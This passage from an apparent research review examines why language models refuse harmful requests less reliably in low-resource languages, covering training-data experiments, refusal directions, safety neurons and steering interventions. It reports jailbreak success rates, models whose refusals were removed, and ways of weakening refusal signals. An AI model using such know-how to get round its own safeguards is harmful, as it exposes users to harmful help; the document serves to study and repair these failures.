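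The self-driving-car cases come closest to testing whether models accept more sacrifices in weaker languages. Jin and colleagues measured six preferences, including how often a model spared the larger group. They combined the six differences between model and human preferences into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squares, which ranges from 0 (perfect agreement) to about 2.45. For most models, this distance barely correlated with a language's number of speakers.

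This does not rule out a foreign-language effect. A model can be the same distance from human preferences whether it saves the larger group too often or too rarely, so the distance does not show the direction of a change. The number of speakers is also a poor measure of a model's proficiency. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to human preferences in Luxembourgish (a distance of 0.37) than in English (0.58), although it has surely seen far more English. A more direct test would measure models' proficiency in each language and compare it with how often they save the larger group.

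Qwen3.5-27B reasoned more from duties in its Hindi explanations. If it had followed the human pattern, it would have reasoned in more utilitarian terms, because Hindi was the weakest language on the native dilemmas. This is weak evidence against the pattern because it comes from one model's explanations, and a model can mention duties and still accept a sacrifice.

Evidence on the role of proficiency is mixed. Khandelwal and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed more across languages than those of ChatGPT and Llama 2, which would be expected if language mattered less to more capable models. Farid and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models improved most in some of their weaker languages, such as Arabic and Hindi, but the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in those two languages than some smaller ones. Better comprehension would also make verdicts more consistent even if there were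 no foreign-language effect. The changes between English and Chinese also show that verdicts can differ between two languages that models handle well.

These studies did not test the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas. Jin and colleagues used only cases involving a car with failed brakes, none of which requires direct physical force. In people, the effect is weak or absent in impersonal dilemmas, so even a model that closely resembled them might show little change in these cases. None of the studies gave models the footbridge and switch cases in several languages, and a brief search found no other study that did, though one may exist.

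None of the studies used process dissociation either, so they could not separate a model's concern for outcomes from its aversion to harm. Li and colleagues found that models kept similar priorities but judged less severely. That finding does not separate the two, because the study did not vary how much good an action would do.

Refusals would complicate a comparison of a model's moral judgments across languages. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3 declined to choose in 12.1% of cases and that newer models did so much more often. To get more answers, they wrote the start of each reply so that the model only had to name whom the car should save. If a model refuses less often in Swahili than in English, it may answer disturbing cases in Swahili that it would decline in English. The share of answered dilemmas in which it accepts a sacrifice could then differ between the languages even if it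 judged each case the same way. Researchers would need to report refusals separately for each language and compare verdicts on the dilemmas that the model answered in both.

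## Whether scarce training data explains the gaps

A language that is short of general text is usually short of safety examples too, so a correlation between unsafe answers and a language's share of the web cannot show which shortage matters. Researchers could test this by training four copies of one model, with much or little Swahili text and with or without Swahili safety examples. If general text matters most, the copies with more of it should refuse harmful requests more reliably, even without Swahili safety examples. If safety examples matter most, adding them should help regardless of how much Swahili text the model was trained on. If they help only the copies trained on more Swahili text, both shortages matter.

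Performance on ordinary tasks gives a clue that is easier to obtain, because only a shortage of general text should also make a model worse at summarising or answering questions in Swahili.

### How uneven the data are

English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Russian accounts for 6.5%, Chinese for 5.6% and Arabic for 0.7%, although Arabic speakers make up 4.1% of the world's population. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, lists Assamese, which has 23.6 million speakers, at 0.004% of pages, though the software that identifies languages probably undercounts those in non-Latin scripts. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a large collection of web text that excludes English, while Russian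 makes up 13.3%. Developers filter and reweight such collections, so these shares are only a rough guide to what any model was trained on.

There is no comparable count of the safety examples that developers use, but published research gives some indication. Yong and colleagues reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and their workshops. Of the 218 papers on safety, 169 covered only English. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Yong and colleagues searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", so they missed some work, and the number of papers is only an indirect measure of training data. A count of datasets is a closer measure, and Krasnodębska and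 colleagues cite a review in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

English has about eight times as many web pages as Chinese and nearly ten times as many safety papers. Because these ratios are so similar, only experiments that change one kind of data and not the other can show which matters.

### Changing text and safety examples separately

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, came closest to running the four-copy experiment. They started with Llama 2 7B before any safety training and translated the same safety examples into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They measured the share of harmful answers, excluding irrelevant ones.

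| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| After safety training in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Extra multilingual text, then the same safety training | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 points |

Every language had the same safety examples, so a shortage of them cannot explain the gap that opened during safety training. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of general text, which would leave the model unable to learn much from examples in Hausa or Kamba. They trained a separate model to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing.

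But the third row gives little support to that explanation. The extra text reduced harmful answers by 2.4 points in both groups and left the gap unchanged. It may have contained too little text in the five low-resource languages to narrow the gap.

Translation quality is another possible cause. The researchers used a fairly small translation model, so the Kamba examples may have been much worse than the French ones. Llama 2 was also a weak model. Before safety training, it gave relevant answers to only 33.0% of requests in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones, so the harm rates cover only a minority of its answers.

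### Training in one language or several

Krasnodębska and colleagues varied only the safety examples. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the ability to refuse, then trained copies on different mixtures of languages. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that drew unsafe answers. The high-resource group is English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and the low-resource group is Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian.

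| Training data | Pairs of answers | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

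A shortage of safety examples could explain the 70B results. Training in English alone left a gap of about 8 points between the two groups, and training in all 12 languages nearly closed it. But the English examples alone produced most of the improvement, lowering the low-resource average from 68.7% to 9.1%. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so some of the further improvement may come from the number of examples rather than the languages.

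For the 8B model, however, English-only training produced fewer unsafe answers in low-resource languages than training in all 12 languages did, and it used a twelfth of the data. The paper's conclusion that English training is not enough therefore rests on the larger model's results. But after that training, the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so some of the model's safety in those languages may come from switching to English.

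The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same method each time. Examples in Latvian reduced unsafe answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, but English examples reduced them to 6.2%. In seven of the 11 other languages, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. Transfer from other languages to English was much weaker. The model trained in Latvian still answered 35% of English requests unsafely.

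Training in one language often made answers in related languages safer. After training in Spanish, 1.9% of answers in Portuguese were still unsafe, and after training in Portuguese, 2.1% of answers in Spanish were. But after training in Latvian, 18.0% of answers were still unsafe in Lithuanian, its closest living relative, compared with 11.3% in German.

The training hardly affected general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, the 8B model averaged 52.4% before training and 52.0–52.4% afterwards, and the 70B model went from 73.0% to 72.7–72.9%. The training affected writing more, usually lowering correctness in short writing tasks, most of all in low-resource languages. The main results do not include refusal rates for harmless requests, so some of the apparent safety could be over-refusal.

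### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues did measure over-refusal. They trained four small models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then again on preferred and rejected answers from the models' own output. The table compares the chat models before and after both stages.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
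| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Both Apertus models became safer while refusing fewer harmless requests, so greater caution alone doesn't explain their improvement. It probably explains at least part of Olmo's. The Llama result depends on the test. On a separate over-refusal benchmark, its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. All four models got worse at mathematics, which the researchers suspect is partly due to the quality of the general instructions they mixed in.

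Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training set as in those it included, which suggests that a language does not need its own safety examples to benefit. More safety training in general, or training in a wider variety of languages, may be enough to improve refusals in the absent languages.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Each safety example for a reasoning model contains a request, a reasoning trace and an answer, so developers also have to choose the trace's language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, 2026) tested this choice on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons in the user's language. The training data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English safety examples with traces. The table shows the average share of safe answers in English, French, Hindi, Spanish and Thai on two sets of harmful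 requests.

| Safety training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English requests and traces | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English traces | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and traces | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Translating the requests accounted for most of the difference. Translating the traces as well added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other. If the second test used 100 requests per language, the 1.0-point difference amounts to five answers out of 500, which could easily be chance.

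The five-week project tested one very small model and used an automatic grader with no human check. The write-up does not report repeated training runs, refusals of harmless requests, or whether the multilingual sets contained more examples in total than the English one. The experiment is a reason to test translated traces on larger models, but it cannot show that the traces improve safety.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on training reasoning models, though they did not compare translated traces with English ones. They used their method, ACTR, to train Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B without human-written refusals. A separate model judged whether the trace was safe and whether the final answer was safe, and ACTR rewarded the model being trained when the two verdicts agreed. ACTR changed only a small set of parameters, chosen because they seemed to carry information from the trace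 to the answer. On two multilingual tests, the resulting models had lower average attack success rates than models trained with competing methods, including in languages outside the training set, and they refused few harmless requests.

This reward does not directly teach a model to refuse, because an unsafe answer also agrees with an unsafe trace. The method presumably works because the models already recognise many harmful requests in their traces, which suggests that they had learned more about safety than their answers showed.

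### Similar resources, different results

The amount of text does not seem to determine safety, because languages with similar amounts can have different rates of unsafe answers. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 9.1 billion words of Lithuanian and 7.7 billion of Slovenian. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 15.4% of harmful requests unsafely in Lithuanian and 33.7% in Slovenian, according to Krasnodębska and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the researchers generated the requests separately in each language. The version without refusals also gave more unsafe answers in Slovenian (58.2%) than in Lithuanian (41.9%), though the difference was proportionally smaller.

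Model size matters too. The original Llama 3.1 70B answered 5.6% of the Latvian requests unsafely, compared with 34.6% for the 8B model. Meta probably trained both on much the same text, so a larger model may learn more from the same small amount of Latvian.

Chinese and English both have plenty of text, but the safety of DeepSeek's models was very different in the two languages. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, tested the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary chat model V3 on harmful requests in both languages. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

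| Type of request | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringing people's rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |

The paper reports that the two models were on average 21.7 points less safe in English. The gap was about 40 points for R1 and less than 4 for V3, which was slightly safer in English on commercial misconduct. DeepSeek built both models on the same pretrained base, so the amount of pretraining text in each language cannot explain why their gaps differ so much. The difference must come from later training or from how R1 uses its reasoning trace.

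The choice of safety data is a plausible cause. The test follows a Chinese standard for generative AI services, and a Chinese company has good reason to train its models to meet that standard in Chinese. But the experiment did not examine DeepSeek's safety data, so it cannot confirm this explanation. The standard may also classify as unsafe some answers about politics that would pass an English-language test, although the gap was just as large for commercial misconduct.

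DeepSeek's models were also least safe in English in the Stanford test, which did not use Chinese rules, but they rarely gave unsafe answers in that test. When Ying and colleagues added jailbreaking techniques to their requests, most of R1's language gap disappeared, and attacks typically succeeded 80–90% of the time in Chinese and 85–95% in English.

DeepSeek's pattern does not generally hold for newer models. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested a group that included models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and MiniMax, and most of the group gave slightly more unsafe answers in Chinese than in English.

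### From a successful repair to a cause

Training a model on examples in a language can close a safety gap even if scarce data didn't cause it. For example, it can make the model more cautious about everything, or strengthen a weak link to refusals the model had already learned in English. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) describes translated examples as activating safety abilities that were dormant in low-resource languages. Researchers can also improve refusals without retraining the model.

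In the RefusEU results, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of requests in high-resource languages and 18.5% in low-resource ones. After English-only training, those rates fell to 1.8% and 3.3%. The gap shrank from 16.5 percentage points to 1.5 without any new examples in low-resource languages, so the lack of such examples was not enough by itself to cause the original gap. However, the training examples closely resembled the test requests, and the model's switching to English may have helped narrow the gap.

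Removing examples tests more directly whether their absence causes a gap. In the 70B model, leaving the six low-resource languages out of the training set raised the rate of unsafe answers from 1.5% to 11.1% in Slovenian and from 0.7% to 5.8% in Slovak. In Polish, the rate fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. Leaving out only English raised the English rate from zero to 2.4%. Missing examples can therefore cause a gap, but its size depends on how much the model learns from the remaining languages.

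Even this test is imperfect, because leaving out six languages also halved the number of examples. Both Llama models had also been through Meta's safety training before other developers removed their refusals, so a few thousand examples may have restored an ability the models had already learned. A model with no previous safety training might depend much more on examples in each language. Starting from such a model and keeping the total number of examples constant would give a fairer estimate.

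## Whether languages share the internal signals that lead to refusal

English-only training made Llama models much safer in Latvian and Slovenian. The shared-representation explanation is that such transfer happens because the languages share internal signals.

Researchers test whether languages share the internal signals that lead to refusal by measuring those signals in many languages and then changing them. Weakening a signal can reduce refusals, and strengthening it can restore some refusals in languages where the model fails to refuse.

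### Measuring a harmfulness direction

To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run many harmful and harmless requests through a model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. They average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) ÷ the length of that difference.

Dividing by the length gives v a length of 1, so that it records only a direction. The harmfulness score of a new request x is the projection of its activations h(x) onto v:

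s(x) = h(x) · v.

The dot means multiplying each number in h(x) by the matching number in v and adding up the products. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (7, 5) for harmful requests and (4, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (6, 4) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8. This is closer to the harmful average's score of 8.2 than to the harmless average's 3.2, so the new request looks more like the harmful group.

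A direction computed from English requests can also score requests in Swahili. If harmful Swahili requests score higher than harmless ones, the two languages share at least part of the signal.

### One direction in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built a dataset called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. They removed harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, then computed a "refusal direction" by the same subtraction. Directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai each influenced refusals in all 14 languages. The directions were also roughly parallel, so the change from harmless to harmful requests looked similar inside the model whatever the language.

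But a shared direction did not guarantee refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of harmful requests in English but 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues blame such failures on weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

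| Model | Separation: English | German | Yoruba | Harmful requests answered: English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |

These figures fit the explanation poorly. In Llama and Qwen, the groups were further apart in Yoruba than in German, yet the models refused far less often in Yoruba. Only Gemma shows the expected order. Something other than separation, at least as the silhouette score measures it, must have made Llama and Qwen refuse less often in Yoruba.

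### Harm that registers without a refusal

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. The table shows the share of requests that the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, 10 high-resource languages | Harmful, 7 medium-resource | Harmful, 6 low-resource | Harmless, 6 low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
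| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The researchers computed one harmfulness direction for each model from the ten high-resource languages together, then used it to score requests in the other languages. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, a figure known as the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including Amharic, in which Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests and Llama 9.8%.

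However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. The made-up scores below show how this could prevent refusals. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 5.

| Requests | Scores in English | Scores in a low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Four harmful | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 |
| Four harmless | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1 |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But the model refuses all four harmful requests in English and none in the low-resource language, a kind of failure *Minionese* calls subthreshold activation. Lowering the threshold to 2 in the low-resource language would make the model refuse all four without refusing a harmless one. The threshold has to suit the language, because the same threshold in English would make the model refuse a harmless request that scores 3.

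Aziz and colleagues found behavior that resembles the example, although a real model does not compare a single number with a threshold. When they added the harmfulness direction to Qwen's activations, the model refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but its refusal rate peaked at a larger addition in those languages than in high-resource ones. Qwen still did not refuse some requests.

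A model that separates harmful from harmless requests along a direction has not necessarily recognised harm. The harmful requests in PolyRefuse come from collections made for attacking models, while the harmless ones are everyday instructions, so the direction may partly reflect subject or style. This could also explain how small models separate the two groups in languages they understand poorly, such as Swahili in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. A familiar word for a weapon might raise a request's score even if the model doesn't understand what the user wants.

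### Resetting the threshold

To repair refusals without changing the model's parameters, Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier from activations in the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one. They set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. While the model answered, the method strengthened the harmfulness signal for requests the classifier marked as harmful and removed it for the others.

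| Model, average of six low-resource languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |

Refusals increased mostly for harmful requests, and scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed. With one competing method, given the same examples, the models refused 59.6% of harmful requests but also 52.8% of harmless ones. That method made the models refuse more often without making them much better at distinguishing the two.

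Much of the improvement in Qwen and Gemma required no examples in the target language. With a threshold set only on high-resource languages, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 15.3 to 38.6 points in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma. In Llama, it fell from 26.6 to 19.0, and rose to 41.5 only after the researchers added examples in the target language. Llama therefore seems to share the signal less evenly across languages.

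For Gemma, the examples also did not have to be in the language being tested. Its classifier scored 0.912 out of 1 on average with examples in that language and 0.908 with examples in a different low-resource language, so the examples probably taught it little that was specific to one language. The language of the examples mattered more for Llama, whose scores were 0.804 and 0.628.

Even with the method, Llama failed to refuse about half of the harmful requests in low-resource languages, and Qwen failed to refuse more than a third. The classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful requests that Gemma still did not refuse, so a better threshold might help there. But it had correctly marked as harmful 67.8% of the requests that Qwen still did not refuse and 50.3% of those that Llama did not refuse. A badly placed threshold cannot explain these failures, because strengthening the signal did not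 produce a refusal even though the classifier had caught the request. Qwen's worst case was Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests but the model refused only 32.2%.

The repair also increased over-refusal in some languages. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by about 9 points to 48.6% in Yoruba and by 14 points to 25.6% in Sinhala.

The gains also appeared on harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited, so machine translation does not explain them. Aziz and colleagues tested these prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages of Indonesia. Refusals rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. But on prompts about sensitive matters specific to the region, Llama still failed to refuse about half of them, even though the classifier had marked them as harmful.

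The automatic judge in this study counted garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, so some of the answers counted as non-refusals were deflections rather than harmful help. Measured refusal rates also depend on the choice of judge. Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful Yoruba requests according to Aziz and colleagues, but 43.4% according to Wang and colleagues, who used the same dataset and translated the answers into English before grading them. When Aziz and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand, their judge disagreed with the human label on 45. It had labeled 32 of those as refusals when the human had not, so their refusal rates are probably somewhat too high.

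### Tests in seven more low-resource settings

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered before and after she added the English refusal direction to its activations.

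| Language | Separation (silhouette) | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | not reported |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

The English direction almost eliminated unsafe compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in the other two languages. The paper gives no refusal rates for harmless requests, so a general increase in refusals could explain some of the improvement.

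Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik worked much less well. Ivanova concludes that they do not reliably influence refusals in any of the languages tested. But the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, so it must contain some of the shared signal. A direction from a language with weak separation may be a noisy estimate. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found that when they had few examples, a direction computed from a low-resource language usually classified requests worse than the shared direction with a reset threshold.

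The similarity between languages also depends on the layer where it is measured. At the layer Ivanova used for the comparison, the Bashkir direction had almost nothing in common with the English one. It was more similar to the English direction at later layers, and the Tajik direction was more similar at earlier layers. Measuring at only one layer can therefore miss a signal that the languages share.

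Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also rewrote them to fit local culture. The researchers then measured how much of the English signal remained in each language:

retained share = (d · e) ÷ (e · e) × 100%.

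Here e is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, and d is the same difference in the other language. The share is 100% if the two are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions.

In Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, the retained share for the translated prompts was below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language combinations, and negative in six. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27.3%. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural content was not the main reason for the weak signal.

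### Disagreements about measures and about facts

Some of these results are compatible despite appearing to conflict, because a silhouette score reflects distance in every dimension it includes, while a harmfulness score uses only one direction. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by an average of four standard deviations along one direction and not at all in 100 other dimensions, with the same amount of random variation in each. The average distance between two requests is then about 14.2 within a group and 14.8 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.04. But along the direction where the groups differ, a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one 99.8% of the time. Ivanova's low silhouette score for Bashkir is therefore compatible with a usable signal, although it does not show that one exists.

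Separation can also be good when the retained share is low. If the English averages are ten standard deviations apart along the direction, a language that retains 27% still has a difference of 2.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.97.

Negative shares are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues. A negative share means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, while an AUC far above 0.5 normally requires them to score higher. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 in Amharic and Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found retained shares of −1.2% and −1.1%, while Aziz and colleagues found that the scores separated harmful from harmless requests well. In these cases the studies disagree about what happens inside the model, not just how to describe it.

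The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the different results for Qwen, because one study used layer 15 and the other used layer 16. But the studies used different prompts, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other used ten languages. Scoring both sets of prompts with both directions would show which of these differences matters.

For Swahili, the intervention results better support Aziz and colleagues' view. Their method raised Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 22.9% to 56.6%, but raised refusals of harmless ones only from 9.0% to 10.4%. Such a selective increase would be very hard to achieve if the high-resource directions held no information about harm in Swahili. Oppong and colleagues did not intervene on the models and describe their evidence as correlational.

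The evidence for a shared signal is weaker in Amharic, where Qwen still failed to refuse most of the time after the intervention. Native speakers who read Qwen's Amharic answers for Oppong and colleagues reported severely corrupted script. Qwen also splits Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before the model can detect harm. The judge may have counted some answers as non-refusals because Qwen could not write a coherent refusal in Amharic.

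### Shared neurons and pathways

A direction summarises the activity of a whole layer. Other researchers have looked within layers for "safety neurons", individual units that matter more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones. If the same neuron is a safety neuron in both Thai and English, it could carry refusals from one language to the other.

*Who Transfers Safety?* identified such neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Languages that shared more of them with English tended to have lower attack success rates. This correlation covers only six languages besides English, and having more training text could explain both the sharing and the lower attack success rates.

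Intervening on the neurons gives better evidence. Changing the shared neurons moved attack success rates by about 6 to 12 percentage points, while changing the same number of random neurons moved them by less than 1.5 points. Changing each language's full set of safety neurons moved them by 26 to 37 points. The average for the full sets also includes English, so the two ranges are not exactly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that much of a model's safety in a given language depends on neurons that the language does not share with English.

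Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, found a larger role for shared neurons. They identified neurons that were important in all six of English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. These made up 0.12–0.15% of the neurons analysed and about a quarter of each language's own set, but produced almost 90% of the full set's effect on safety. The two studies examined different parts of the model and defined neurons differently, which may explain why their results differ.

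Xie and colleagues also copied the neurons' average state during English and Chinese refusals into each model while it answered in other languages. The attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3-8B, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma-2-9B. This supports the idea that the languages share a signal, but the effect in Llama was small, and the main results do not show how often the models refused harmless requests.

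They then trained the models on safe answers in several languages and limited the changes to different groups of neurons. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Neurons that training could change | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| Shared by six languages | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| Same number, chosen from English only | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| All neurons analysed | 5.5% | 4.7% |

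The choice of neurons affected safety much less than the training itself did, so the success of this training is weak evidence that the shared neurons are special. Training only the shared neurons did, however, avoid a loss of mathematical ability in Qwen. Its accuracy on multilingual mathematics problems fell from 56.0% to 44.4% when training could change all the neurons, but was 58.0% when training could change only the shared ones. Training the shared neurons also lowered average attack success rates in five languages that the researchers had not used to identify those neurons, from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen and from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama.

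Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, studied pathways, which are links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. They counted a link if the two neurons were active together more consistently on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if changing the first strongly affected the second. They compared English with nine other languages and again found that languages with more shared pathways were safer. They argue that harmful requests in the less safe languages often do not reach the pathway to refusal, even though the model understands them. Their main example is a model that answers a factual question correctly in a language but also complies with a harmful request in it. This shows that the model knows some of the language, but not that it recognised the harm.

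In Qwen3-8B, intervening on the shared pathways changed the attack success rate on one benchmark by 59 points, while intervening on the full set, which includes the shared ones, changed it by only 50. If each pathway contributed separately to safety, the full set would have had at least as large an effect, so the size of these effects is hard to interpret. The shared pathways matter, but these results don't establish how much of a language's safety depends on them. The three studies also share an author, Fei Shen, and used the same two benchmarks and automatic grader, so they are not independent confirmations.

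### Models that write a reasoning trace

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that answered without a reasoning trace. Larger models may share more of their internal signals between languages, and a trace gives a model more points at which to refuse or comply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined four open reasoning models and suggests that refusal is less concentrated in one place in them than in ordinary chat models. A reasoning model's refusals may also depend on neurons that link the trace to the answer, which the studies of shared safety neurons did not look for.

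*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, by Kompella and Mahajan, is an exception because the main model it studies, Sarvam-30B, writes a reasoning trace. The study also made better comparisons than PolyRefuse by pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a similar harmless one, so the topic and style of the requests should have had less influence on the harmfulness directions.

In the middle of the model, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of five Indian languages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages was about 60–67% as large in the Indian languages as in English. By Oppong and colleagues' measure, the Indian languages would retain roughly 53–60% of the English signal, far more than the African languages did in smaller models. Sarvam's developers built it for Indian languages, so these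 results may be weak evidence about languages that a model has seldom seen.

The languages had much less in common near the output. In most of its layers, Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 specialised components called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of the ten with each Indian language in the middle of the model, but at most two in the last layer. The model could therefore process a harmful request in Tamil much like one in English in its middle layers, yet fail to refuse it because the later layers process the two languages differently. The researchers proposed this as a possible cause of the safety gap, but did not test it by changing which experts the model used.

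When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal once, as the model read the request, the change faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they strengthened it again at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. With a random change of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. The signal can therefore cause refusals in Indian languages, but it seems to do so gradually, as the model writes. Some of this effect may have come from reasoning in English, since Sarvam wrote most of its trace in English letters even when the request was in an Indian language.

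## Whether the language of the reasoning trace changes the answer

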